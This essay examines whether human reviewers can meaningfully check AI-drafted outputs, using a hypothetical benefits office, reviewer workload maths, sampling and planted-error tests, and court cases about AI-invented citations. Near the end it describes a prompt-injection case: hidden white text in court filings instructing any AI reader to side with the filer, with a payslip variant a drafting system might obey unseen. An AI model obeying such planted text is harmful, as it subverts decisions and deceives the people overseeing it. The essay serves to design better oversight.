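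Starting again takes much longer when the output is long. If A has spent two days reviewing a 60-page housing strategy drafted by the system, the office will want B to use A's work. A then needs to record as she works which version she read, which figures she compared with which source, and what still worries her. B could rely on these notes for routine comparisons that a clerk might have done, but she should read the whole document herself before she signs. Similarly, the signer of the Acid Rain certificate must have examined the submission personally, but may rely on asking the people who gathered the information when certifying that it is accurate.

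A's doubts are the most important thing to preserve. She may have noticed that Mr Hale's income looked too high but had to leave before she could check his payslips. If she told nobody, B might miss the problem and approve a letter that A would have stopped. The office can reduce this risk by asking reviewers to put a letter on hold as soon as something looks wrong, with a short note saying why. A note such as "Income too high? Check payslips" takes a few seconds to type, and B can't approve the letter until she has answered it.

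## How much can one named reviewer check?

Officer A has seven hours a day for reviews, and a proper review takes six minutes, so she can check 70 letters a day. The AI system drafts 120 a day. If A clears the queue every day, she has 3.5 minutes for each letter. If she spends six minutes on each, 50 more letters are left over every day, and after 20 working days the backlog is 1,000. A claimant whose letter joins the queue at that point waits about 14 working days for A to open it.

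Six minutes is also enough only when A finds nothing wrong. Suppose correcting a bad draft takes another 20 minutes, because she has to look up payslips and rewrite the decision. If she found all six bad drafts in a day's letters, correcting them would take two extra hours, enough time to review 20 other letters. Approving a letter is always her quickest option, and she falls further behind with each error she finds.

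### Why two officers are barely enough

If B reviews letters alongside A instead of only covering for her, they can check 140 a day between them when both are in. Each is away 30 days a year, so only one is in on about 53 days, and neither on three or four. Over the year they have time for 30,800 letters and receive 30,000, so reviews take up 97 percent of their time.

Each day with only one officer adds 50 letters to the queue, and the pair can clear only 20 of these a day once both are back. One day's illness therefore takes two and a half days to make up. If A takes two weeks' leave, the office is 500 letters behind when she returns and needs five weeks without another absence to catch up.

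Any queue behaves like this when the people serving it have little time to spare. Reviewers can't use a quiet hour to get ahead, because nobody can review a letter that doesn't exist yet. The less spare time they have, the longer a backlog takes to clear, and with almost none it is still there when the next one arrives.

The simplest textbook model has one reviewer, with random variation in both arrivals and review times. The average wait before a review begins is the average review time multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of her time spent reviewing. With reviews averaging six minutes, the average wait is 24 minutes when she is busy 80 percent of the time, 54 minutes at 90 percent, and almost ten hours at 99 percent. Waits at the benefits office would probably be even longer near full capacity, because the model assumes brief fluctuations, while a holiday lasts for days or weeks.

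### What happened when code reviewers' work doubled

Software companies already have this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. It covers 196,212 *pull requests*, proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of adopted pull requests per engineer within a year.

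By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests to check. The median request had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. He and colleagues also separated reviews in which a person wrote a comment from silent approvals. Commented reviews fell from about 39 to 21 percent of pull requests, while silent approvals stayed at about half. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention and approved the remaining pull requests without it, though some silent approvals surely came from people who had read the code and had nothing to add.

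The company made up much of the shortfall with software. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19 percent to 84 percent over the period, and the company eventually approved some changes automatically. Even so, reviews with comments never returned to their earlier speed.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and the share it adopted fell only from 91 to 85 percent. But adoption is a poor measure of quality once reviewers have become more lenient, and a change is reversed only if someone notices the mistake. These measures would work even less well for the benefits office, because a broken program tends to annoy its users immediately, while a claimant who is wrongly refused may give up.

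The evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors cause it. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many coding agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

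### What doctors miss

In 2013 Singh and colleagues published a survey of primary care practitioners in the US Department of Veterans Affairs, who reported an average of 63 electronic alerts a day about test results. Nearly 70 percent of the 2,590 respondents said this was more than they could manage effectively, and 30 percent said they had missed results in a way that delayed a patient's care, according to ECRI's *"Information Overload" Cited for Missed Test Results in EHRs* (2013). The survey question covered only the past year (I.M. Matters, 2013). The answers are self-reported, and about half of the 5,001 people invited didn't respond, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

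*Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* describes individual failures in the same health system. One clinician covering for a colleague received more than 200 notifications in a day and missed an abnormal result. Another went through several results at once, overlooked a positive stool test, and so never ordered the follow-up colonoscopy. Because the investigation started from failures, it can't show how often they happen, but the covering clinician's day resembles one of the 53 days when A or B has 120 letters to check alone.

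Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-written replies, four of which contained errors, and recorded what the doctors would have sent. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, the average doctor missed two thirds of the errors, and only one doctor caught all four.

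Some of the errors were dangerous. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that one draft treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and only five doctors flagged it. Yet 90 percent of the doctors said afterwards they trusted the AI's performance.

If A also missed two thirds of the errors, four wrong letters would leave the office every day, or 1,000 a year. But Biro and colleagues didn't vary the number of messages, so they can't say how many of the missed errors were due to workload. The doctors were also working in a simulation, with no real patients at risk.

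Other evidence is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Perhaps people check more carefully when most drafts contain errors. The review also warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot, which matters for A too. She can check an income figure against a payslip, but nothing on the page will show her that the system left out an allowance.

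### Sixty thousand refusals a month

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna used software called PxDx to compare each treatment with a list of diagnoses for which it would pay. When the two didn't match, a company doctor signed the refusal. Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a ..."

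Patients knew who had signed their refusals. One patient, himself a doctor, received a letter from a named medical director refusing to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. She had refused about 60,000 claims in a single month, which would take 20 hours at the average pace and 6,000 hours at six minutes each. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal of the test, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test was done.

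Cigna also kept records for each doctor, but used them to track speed. Its medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Cigna could hardly rely on appeals to reveal mistakes either, since it estimated that only 5 percent of patients would file one.

Cigna (2023) called the coverage a misrepresentation and said PxDx speeds up payments for a small number of relatively cheap procedures. The check happens after treatment, so according to Cigna it doesn't deny anyone care, and doctors can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected diagnosis code. The company also says PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm" (InsuranceNewsNet, *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*). PxDx does seem much simpler than the system in the benefits office, but the doctor's position is similar because she approves a result that software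 has already produced.

The central dispute is whether doctors looked at the claims. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* (Becker's Payer Issues) reports the company's account that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. That limit is compatible with the former doctor's story, since a doctor who finishes 50 in ten seconds can immediately ask for 50 more.

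Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. The insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the system. The judge rejected this reading as contrary to the plans' wording, because it would let an algorithm decide while a director merely "pushes the button".

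The judge had to assume at this stage that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that anyone spent 1.2 seconds on a claim. Cigna also provided evidence that three of the six patients' claims had never gone through PxDx, and the patients had no evidence to rebut it. Two named patients remained by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and trial is set for 30 November 2027.

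### Reading 70 letters well or 120 quickly

How many errors A would catch in 3.5 minutes is anyone's guess. Suppose she catches 50 percent of the bad letters at that pace and 80 percent when she takes six minutes. On an average day with six bad drafts, the office's options would compare like this:

| What the office does | Letters reviewed | Bad letters sent | Letters left waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
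| A reads everything quickly | 120 | 3.0 | 0 |
| A reads 70 properly and the rest wait | 70 | 0.7 | 50 |
| A reads a random 70 properly and the rest go out unread | 70 | 3.2 | 0 |
| A reads the 70 riskiest properly, including 5 of the 6 bad ones, and the rest go out unread | 70 | 2.0 | 0 |
| A and B read everything properly | 120 | 1.2 | 0 |
| A reads a random 20 properly and the rest go out unread | 20 | 5.2 | 0 |

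On these figures, hurrying through all 120 letters is about as safe as sending 50 of them unread. But if A hurries, the file will contain 120 approvals and look much better, so the office may not notice a risk it would have known about if it had sent 50 letters unread.

A daily cap of 70 lets the fewest bad letters out, but only by keeping 50 claimants a day waiting. It is most useful as a warning to the manager, who can ignore a tired reviewer more easily than a growing pile of letters. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations in *Human review* to give reviewers a "manageable caseload" and enough time, but lets them choose the number. The cap has to apply to the whole day, unlike Cigna's limit of 50 claims at a time, and the office has to decide in advance what happens to the 71st letter.

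A right to refuse works similarly. A should be able to tell her manager at noon that she can't review any more letters properly that day, and the manager should have to record it. The right is useless if A's appraisal counts cleared letters, as Cigna's scorecards did, because refusing would lower her score. And if the letters she refuses go straight to B, who is just as busy, B will have the same problem.

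Sorting cases by risk makes better use of the same seven hours, provided the sorting is accurate. Code reviewers already use AI for some of this sorting. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25 percent of respondents used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention, and 13 percent used it to choose between pull requests. The benefits office should be wary of letting the drafting system do the sorting. The system counted Mr Hale's back wages as monthly income, so it would probably class his refusal as a routine case of excess income and put it in the unread pile.

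Sorting the letters by what a mistake would do to the claimant would be safer. If 40 of the 120 letters are refusals, A could read all of those and a random 30 of the 80 awards. The sample would show whether mistakes in awards are as harmless as the office thinks, since an award that is too small can also lead to someone losing their home. He et al. similarly recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

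Adding another reviewer is the most reliable remedy. If Officer C also reviewed full-time, the office would have time for 46,200 letters a year, and fewer than two officers would be in on about 10 days instead of 56. All three would spend only about 65 percent of their review time on letters. The spare time would stop one holiday from causing a five-week backlog, though a finance department may see it as waste.

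Some organisations could also have the AI system write fewer drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined a New York health system whose software drafted a reply to every patient message, although 80 percent of the messages got no reply. Staff used 19.4 percent of the drafts, and the rest gave them more to look through. Fewer drafts would help the benefits office less, because every claimant needs a letter and a caseworker would have to write any that the system didn't.

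### What a sample of 20 can find

A takes two hours to read 20 letters, so A may want to check only a sample. The State of Oregon says a sample may be enough for repetitive work such as AI-assisted optical character recognition, which turns scanned pages into text.

Suppose A draws 20 of the 120 letters at random and recognises every bad one she reads. The chance that all six bad letters are among the 100 she doesn't read is

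100/120 × 99/119 × 98/118 × 97/117 × 96/116 × 95/115 ≈ 0.33.

She therefore finds at least one bad letter on about 67 percent of days, and the office learns something about the batch from her sample. But she checks only a sixth of the letters, so on average she catches one of the six bad ones each day and the other five go out.

A single day's sample doesn't measure the batch well either. If A finds one bad letter among the 20, the whole batch could plausibly contain from one to 27 bad letters, at 95 percent confidence. After a month of 400 sampled letters, an error rate of 5 percent would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, which is accurate enough to notice if a software update doubles the errors.

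The office could hold the batch whenever the sample contains a bad letter. It would then send fewer bad letters, about two a day on average, all on days when the sample was clean. But A would have to spend 12 hours reading all 120 letters on two days out of three. Holding the batch makes sense when errors are rare enough that A seldom has to do this.

Sampling is also more useful when errors share a cause than when they are random typing errors, because finding one can help the office find others. If A finds one letter that confuses back wages with monthly income, the office can search the day's other drafts for back wages and may catch several more.

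This is why sampling usually works better as an addition to individual review. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used software to help write 7,545 clinic notes over two months and evaluated 356 of them (4.7 percent) for invented statements, omissions and other errors. The sample tested the software, and each physician could still edit the other notes. The ICO also wants organisations to write down their sampling method, the sample size, and the error rate they will tolerate, preferably before anyone sees the results.

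### How to tell whether anyone is reading

The office can measure how long A spends on each letter. If she approves a four-page refusal in two seconds, she hasn't read it. A long time is weaker evidence that she checked the letter carefully. She may have left it open during lunch, and the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot had checked them missed more defects without spending noticeably less time. Averages can also hide unread letters, since a reviewer who spends 12 minutes on half her letters and none on the rest averages six.

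Batch approval can make recorded review times misleading. A doctor might study a list of 50 claims for an hour and then approve them all with one click, and the software would record almost no time for each. An office that wants to use these times should have its reviewers open and approve each item separately.

The office can also measure how often A changes a draft. With a 5 percent error rate, she should correct about 30 of the 600 letters a week, so a week with no corrections would be alarming. But the office has to know the error rate first, for example from a sample that someone else has read carefully. Otherwise it can't tell whether a lack of corrections is due to a careless reviewer or a good drafting system.

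Reviewers can also edit a draft without fixing its error. Medical Economics reports that in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, at least 65 percent of the doctors missed each error, but no more than 45 percent sent the bad draft unedited. At least a fifth of the doctors therefore edited each bad draft and left the error in it. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, researchers often use *edit distance*, which measures how much of a text someone has changed. Rewriting the greeting counts as a bigger change on that measure than correcting one wrong letter in a drug's name.

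The ICO expects organisations to keep override logs, which record when a reviewer rejects the system's answer and why. The reasons make a log more informative than a count of edits, because an entry such as "counted back wages as income" shows that A compared the draft with the file. But some overrides are wrong, and the ICO suggests having a way to reverse decisions in case there is "one rogue human reviewer". A log can also discourage overrides. If A has to write a paragraph whenever she disagrees with the system and nothing when she agrees, she will agree more often when she is busy. The office could offset this by asking her to note what she checked in a few randomly chosen approvals.

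Planted errors come closest to measuring how often A catches mistakes. Each day, the manager adds one draft with a known mistake to the queue and counts how many A stops. If she stops 40 of 50 over ten weeks, her true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 66 and 90 percent. The ICO suggests a similar test called "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to see whether a reviewer's input is meaningful.

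The result depends on which errors the manager plants. A misspelt street name is easier to find than a missing allowance, so A could score well on easy errors and still let Mr Hale's letter go out. The planted drafts should copy mistakes the system has really made, in roughly the same proportions. A may also read more carefully while she knows a test is running. That helps if testing is continuous, but a two-week trial would overstate how well she reads for the rest of the year.

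The software must also remove every planted letter before the evening post, whether or not A approves it. Otherwise a real claimant could receive a refusal that the office wrote as a test.

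## Who answers when a bad output gets through?

Lawyers offer the best evidence on this question, because US federal courts require a person to sign every written motion. If a motion cites cases that an AI system invented, the judge can penalise everyone who signed it, including people who never read it. Their firm is supposed to share the responsibility but sometimes doesn't. The same approach could be harsh on Officer A, who can't turn down work as easily as a senior lawyer can. Before blaming her, the city should find out what she knew, how much time she had and whether she could have stopped the letter.

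### What a lawyer's signature certifies

The duty comes from *Rule 11* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in US federal courts. At least one lawyer who formally represents a party must sign each paper in their own name, and the court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission. Any of the party's lawyers may sign, so in the terms used for the benefits office, the rule requires a recorded role rather than a named reviewer.

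A lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the paper's legal arguments, and that evidence supports its factual claims or probably will. The lawyer may turn out to be wrong, but must have made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" before presenting the paper.

The committee that drafts the rule explained in 1983 that judges should avoid hindsight and ask what it was reasonable to believe when the lawyer signed. Good faith alone is no longer enough, but judges can consider how much time the lawyer had and whether he depended on a client or another lawyer for information.

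A lawyer presents a paper by signing it, filing it, or relying on it later in the case, and makes the same certification each time. By analogy, if A approved Mr Hale's refusal in good faith but kept defending it after seeing his payslips, that would be a second failing, probably worse than missing the error.

### Should the firm pay too?

In a case unrelated to AI, the Supreme Court once held that this rule let courts penalise only the person who signed. Ray LeFlore represented a man who accused Marvel Entertainment Group and others of infringing the copyright in his film script. When the defendants pointed to documents that gave them the right to develop it, LeFlore alleged that they had forged his client's signatures. The trial judge found that nobody had sufficiently investigated this claim and imposed a $100,000 sanction on LeFlore's law firm.

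His partner, Radovan Pavelic, objected that the firm hadn't existed for much of the case, and the judge moved half of the sanction to LeFlore personally. Pavelic also argued that the firm shouldn't pay anything, since the rule at the time provided for sanctions on "the person who signed", and eight of the nine justices agreed.

Scalia (1989), in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group*, relied mainly on the rule's wording, but he also defended the result. A lawyer who signs a filing states that he has applied his own judgement, and he can't leave that to a subordinate or a partner. The rule is meant to teach him that a filing "is not a 'team effort' but in the last analysis yours alone". Scalia also thought the lawyer would take more care if he knew that the judge wouldn't divert part of the penalty to his firm.

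Justice Marshall dissented. He agreed that a signature gives the court one person who can answer questions about a paper, perhaps years after it was filed, but saw no reason why that should protect the firm. A lawyer might be even more careful if his mistake could cost his colleagues money, and the firm would have a reason to monitor him. Marshall wanted the trial judge, who knows the facts, to divide the penalty.

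The rule's drafting committee sided with Marshall in 1993. Judges can now sanction any lawyer, firm or party that broke the rule or is responsible for the violation, and a firm must share responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. That requirement was still in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure in May 2026. The committee expected that judges would still usually sanction the signer, because he still can't delegate his duty to the court.

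Marshall's arrangement is the better model for the benefits office, though neither justice had evidence about which one produces better filings. Scalia imagined a lawyer who decides how carefully to read, but A's manager decides how many letters she gets. Penalizing only A therefore can't fix the most likely cause of a poor review, which is too many letters.

The committee seems to have recognised this problem. It noted that government agencies and other institutions often restrict what their own lawyers can decide. In such cases a judge can investigate whether someone else caused the violation and, in unusual circumstances, sanction them instead of the lawyer who presented the paper.

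### Three signatures and eight invented cases

In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a family sued over a hoverboard that they blamed for a fire. Three of their lawyers signed motions to keep certain evidence from the jury. Eight of the nine cases the motions cited didn't exist, according to Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations*.

Rudwin Ayala wrote the draft and uploaded it to an AI platform run by his firm, Morgan & Morgan. Reason's *Sanctions on Lawyers for Filing Motion Containing AI-Hallucinated Cases* (2025) reproduces his prompts, which include "add more case law regarding motions in limine" (requests for rulings on evidence before trial). He said he had never used AI this way before, and he didn't check the cases it added. T. Michael Morgan, who supervised him, and Taly Goody, a local lawyer with her own firm, signed the motions without reading them.

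Judge Kelly Rankin fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each. LawSites' *Federal Judge Sanctions Morgan & Morgan Attorneys for AI-Generated Fake Cases* (2025) reports that Morgan and Goody argued they shouldn't be responsible for motions they hadn't drafted. Rankin replied that "blind reliance on another attorney" can be an improper delegation of the signer's duty. He compared them to someone who is bound by a contract they signed without reading. He warned lawyers to make their inquiry before letting someone else sign for them.

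The judge didn't have to find that anyone meant to deceive him. He imposed lighter penalties because the lawyers had since withdrawn the motions, admitted using AI, paid the other side's costs and introduced new safeguards. Morgan called the risk of invented cases entering the law "a nauseatingly frightening thought" in his *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause* (2025).

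Rankin decided against sanctioning Morgan & Morgan because the firm had trained its employees not to use AI as Ayala did, and because it now makes users of its AI platform acknowledge that they must verify the output. Bloomberg Law's *Morgan & Morgan Lawyers Fined for 'Hallucinated' AI Citations* gives only the second reason.

This is slightly at odds with a rule that normally makes firms share responsibility. One possible explanation is that the 1993 committee linked the firm's share to cases in which the opposing side asks for sanctions, because the lawyers then get 21 days to withdraw the paper first. But in *Wadsworth* the judge raised the matter himself. Even so, it is odd that a firm can avoid responsibility because of its training when the founder's son was one of the people who signed without reading.

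### Clients who signed nothing

The Wadsworths' lawyers withdrew the motions, and Rankin observed that the family had essentially lost the chance to make good arguments about what the jury should see.

A client can lose its whole case over its lawyer's AI errors, even though Rule 11 forbids judges to fine a client for its lawyer's baseless legal arguments. In a New York trademark case, the lawyer Steven Feldman three times filed papers containing nonexistent cases or misattributed quotations. Judge Katherine Polk Failla decided to enter judgment against his client, a company called Affable Avenue, according to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026).

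Mr Hale is in a similar position. He didn't choose the drafting system or Officer A, and he can be evicted before anyone has worked out whose fault the letter was. The office should therefore correct the decision in his case before it settles who is to blame.

Judges also consider a lawyer's circumstances. Smith (2025) reports in *NY Judge Declines Monetary Sanctions Over Fake AI Citations* that a magistrate judge in another New York case declined to impose a fine because the error was unintentional and the lawyer's husband had recently died. A reviewer can thus be responsible for a mistake without deserving much of a penalty.

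### Firms that already had a policy

On 9 April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. The opposing lawyers noticed that some of its citations were wrong. Nine days later the firm admitted, in its letter *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), that some of the errors were AI "hallucinations" (things an AI system has made up). It attached a schedule of corrections.

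In *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, Wilbur (2026) reports that the firm required lawyers to complete training that told them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and to check every AI-generated citation before sending it to a court. Nobody followed this policy for the motion that contained the errors. The firm's ordinary citation check should have caught them whatever their origin, but it failed too.

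Andrew Dietderich, the partner who wrote the letter, took personal responsibility under the bankruptcy court's equivalent of Rule 11. He also called the opposing lawyers to thank them and apologise. The firm reviewed how the errors had happened and reread its other filings in the case, which went beyond the empty ritual of taking responsibility that Thompson criticised. When the letter was written, the firm was still considering whether to change its training and review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026).

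Hobson (2026), in *When Policy Isn't Enough*, concludes that someone must be responsible for verification, and discusses giving one person the explicit job of checking AI-assisted work before it goes further. He suspects that people at the firm assumed someone else had checked. That is plausible, but the court's rules already made whoever signed the motion answerable for it. Adding a verifier would help if she had time to look up each case and the motion couldn't leave without her approval. Otherwise she would be a verifier in name only, and the signer might read even less carefully because he trusted her.

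In *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), the English High Court considered two lawyers who had cited fictitious cases in separate proceedings. It decided that neither should face contempt proceedings. Ahmed and Akhter, in *Managing AI at the coalface*, take from the ruling that lawyers are fully accountable for verifying their references and can't pass that responsibility on to the AI tool.

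The judges also addressed law firm partners and heads of *chambers*, the groups in which English barristers share premises and staff. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that these leaders must take "practical and effective measures" to make sure everyone understands their duties when using AI. In future cases of this kind, the court will ask whether they have done so.

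The word "effective" makes the English standard demanding. Sullivan & Cromwell's policy was practical, but it didn't work. A court that applied the standard strictly would want to know whether a firm had ever tested its policy, for instance by checking the citations in ten recent filings. Morgan & Morgan's training helped it avoid a sanction, but training is weak evidence of care if nobody checks whether people follow it.

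Some judges order improvements instead of fines. In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine told a lawyer who had filed unchecked AI citations to take a course and create "clear procedures" at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). This is probably the most useful example for the benefits office, because a working procedure helps the next claimant more than a fine on A would.

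A ban on AI may not protect the person in charge either. Wilbur describes *Reddy v. Saroya*, a Canadian case in which an outside contractor drafted a court document containing invented citations. The Alberta Court of Appeal held the lawyer who used the document ultimately responsible, even though he had banned AI tools at his firm.

### Reasonable steps

Noon reported that a senior manager at a British bank must be able to show that she took reasonable steps to oversee the AI used in her business area, which is a broader responsibility than answering for a single document.

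She can't read every loan decision, and nobody expects her to. Her steps would more likely include choosing who reviews the decisions, making sure those people have enough time, and responding when the error rate goes up. One wrongly refused loan is therefore weak evidence against her. She would have a much harder time defending herself if a monthly report showed that reviewers had twice as many cases as they could read and she filed it without acting.

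What counts as reasonable also depends on how long someone has been in the job, which matters most for temporary cover under the 12-week rule. A stand-in who inherited an overloaded queue on Monday bears little blame for it by Wednesday, but after two months she is partly responsible for it.

The benefits office isn't a bank, so this duty doesn't apply to A's manager, but it is still a good standard for her. A lawyer's duty concerns one paper, like A's duty to Mr Hale's letter, while a senior manager's duty concerns the conditions in which other people work. If the office applies only the first kind of duty, it will always find A responsible when it investigates.

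### The person nearest the accident

Elish argued in 2019 that a human operator can become a *moral crumple zone*, protecting a machine and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame when the system fails. The term comes from the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside.

A could easily end up in that position. The developers, her manager and the head of digital services all contributed to Mr Hale's letter, but only A signed it.

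Blame can also fall on a junior employee who signed nothing. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) described a case in which the judge's staff found hallucinated material in a senior New York lawyer's brief. She then fired a new lawyer who had helped prepare it and had used AI in this case and at least two others. The court complained that she hadn't explained why she didn't read the cases herself, or why she fired the new lawyer when the mistake could have been a lesson. She had also not checked the cases before asking a local colleague to sign and file the brief, which exposed him to a sanction.

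This case only partly fits Elish's idea, because the new lawyer did choose to use AI. But firing that lawyer made the senior lawyer's role look smaller than it was.

Someone asked to sign can also refuse, which in some cases is a good reply to Elish. Judge Rankin advised lawyers who haven't made a reasonable inquiry that "they should not sign the document". Courts strike out unsigned papers, so a lawyer who refuses stops the filing, at least until a colleague agrees to sign it. Morgan was Ayala's supervisor, so he could hardly claim that anybody had forced him. Someone who can stop an output but approves it unread has more control than a person in Elish's crumple zone.

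How well this reply works for A depends on what happens when she refuses to sign a letter. If the letter stays in the queue and her manager has to find another reviewer, her signature is a real safeguard. If the software sends unread letters at six o'clock anyway, or if she would lose her job for clearing only 70 a day, she has little real power to refuse.

Pressure to sign seems to reduce a reviewer's blame without removing all of it, because the reviewer could still have refused, even if refusing would have been hard. By signing, A tells the post room and Mr Hale that somebody has checked the letter. If nobody has, she has misled them, however unfair her workload is. The doctor at Cigna who signed refusals of about 60,000 claims in a month worked in a system her employer designed, but she could presumably have noticed that nobody can review that many.

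### When is it fair to blame the reviewer?

It is fair to blame A for a bad letter only if she met certain conditions before she approved it:

1. **Knowledge.** She knew that the letter was hers to review and what she was supposed to check.
2. **Competence.** She had the training to recognise this kind of error.
3. **Time.** She had long enough for a proper review, given everything else in the queue.
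4. **Authority.** She could have stopped the letter without being punished for it.
5. **A usable record.** Someone can now establish which version she approved and what she could see when she approved it.

The sources already described give some support to most of these conditions. Thompson excuses people who act in ignorance or under compulsion, which covers much of the first and fourth conditions. The committee behind Rule 11 told judges to consider how much time the signer had and, when choosing a sanction, whether the responsible person has legal training. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, notes that the British government asks in its guidance for reviewers with enough expertise, time and authority.

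A court may treat a missing condition only as a reason for a smaller penalty, but A can still be free of all ethical blame, because nobody can reasonably blame her for missing something she was never trained to see.

The record is a different sort of condition because it affects whether the city can tell if A was careless, not whether she was. Without a log, the city would be guessing, and it shouldn't punish her on that basis.

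Even if reviewers can always find a missing condition, someone is usually still to blame, because the responsibility moves to whoever left that condition unmet. Someone decided not to train A, and someone set her quota. A also has a duty to report the problems she can see. She may not realise that her training left out back wages, but she knows when she has 3.5 minutes for a letter that needs six.

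### What the record has to show

Hopkins describes a Florida case, *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, in which a lawyer told an appeal court that he had found the invented cases in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. The uncorrected draft reached the court anyway. If his account is true, the review worked and the failure came afterwards.

This is another reason to tie A's approval to the exact text she read, as the EU's rule on changes after sign-off suggests. The office's software should also block any other version from being sent.

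The record should also include both the files the system received and what A saw of them, because the two can differ. In a Connecticut case, *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, a man without a lawyer hid tiny white text in his court filings instructing any AI system that read them to agree with him. The trick failed because the court wasn't using AI. But if a claimant hid such an instruction in a scanned payslip, the drafting system might follow it while A saw only an ordinary page. An investigator who had only the printed page would wonder how A had missed a strange decision.

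A person's name on a document doesn't prove that they put it there. Hopkins also discusses *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had neither produced nor certified them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and then asked her. A typed "Officer A" at the foot of a letter is equally weak evidence that Officer A approved it. The approval should come from Officer A's own account, and Officer A should be able to see a list of everything approved under her name.

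Judging her fairly would be easier if the record also included the number of letters in her queue that day, the notice telling her she was on duty, and any hold or warning she had entered. The software can store most of this automatically. Managers might be less keen to keep the warnings, since those are the entries most likely to embarrass them.

### Five ways to send Mr Hale the wrong letter

In each case, Mr Hale received a refusal he should not have got. The four columns about people and the office give an ethical judgement. The last column is a rough guess at the legal result, which depends on the country, the benefits law and the staff's contracts. Rule 11 would apply only if a lawyer presented a paper about the case to a US federal court.

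| What happened | Officer A | Officer B | Their manager | The office | Likely legal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A had enough time and missed the error | Some blame if she skipped a check, little if she made it and slipped | None | None, unless A's reviews were known to be poor | Must fix the system that made the error | City corrects the decision and pays what it owes. A could face a warning if she was careless |
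| A had warned that she was overloaded | Little, though she should have held the letter if she could | None, unless she ignored a request to help and had time | Most of the blame if she could have reduced the load | Most of it if it refused the manager more staff | City corrects and pays. Disciplining A would be hard to justify |
| A was ill, and nobody told B that she was on duty | None | None | Blame for not telling B | Blame if its software sends unread letters | City corrects and pays. The manager may have to explain herself |
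| The text changed after A's sign-off | None for the new text | None | Some if she knew that staff edited approved letters | Blame for letting an unapproved version leave | City corrects and pays. A has a good defence if the record shows her version |
| No one was named | No more than any other caseworker, unless she signed | The same as A | Blame for not assigning the letter | Blame for having no system to assign it | City corrects and pays. Disciplining one caseworker would need evidence of what she did |

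The city owes Mr Hale the same thing in every row. He shouldn't have to prove that A was careless to get paid, or wait while the city decides who was at fault.

The first row is hard to judge because good reviewers also miss errors. On the invented figures used earlier, A misses 0.7 bad letters a day when she reads 70 properly, or between three and four a week. Mr Hale's letter could easily be one of those. One missed error can't show whether A was careless, so the manager should look at whether she opened Mr Hale's payslips and how her catch rate compares with her colleagues'.

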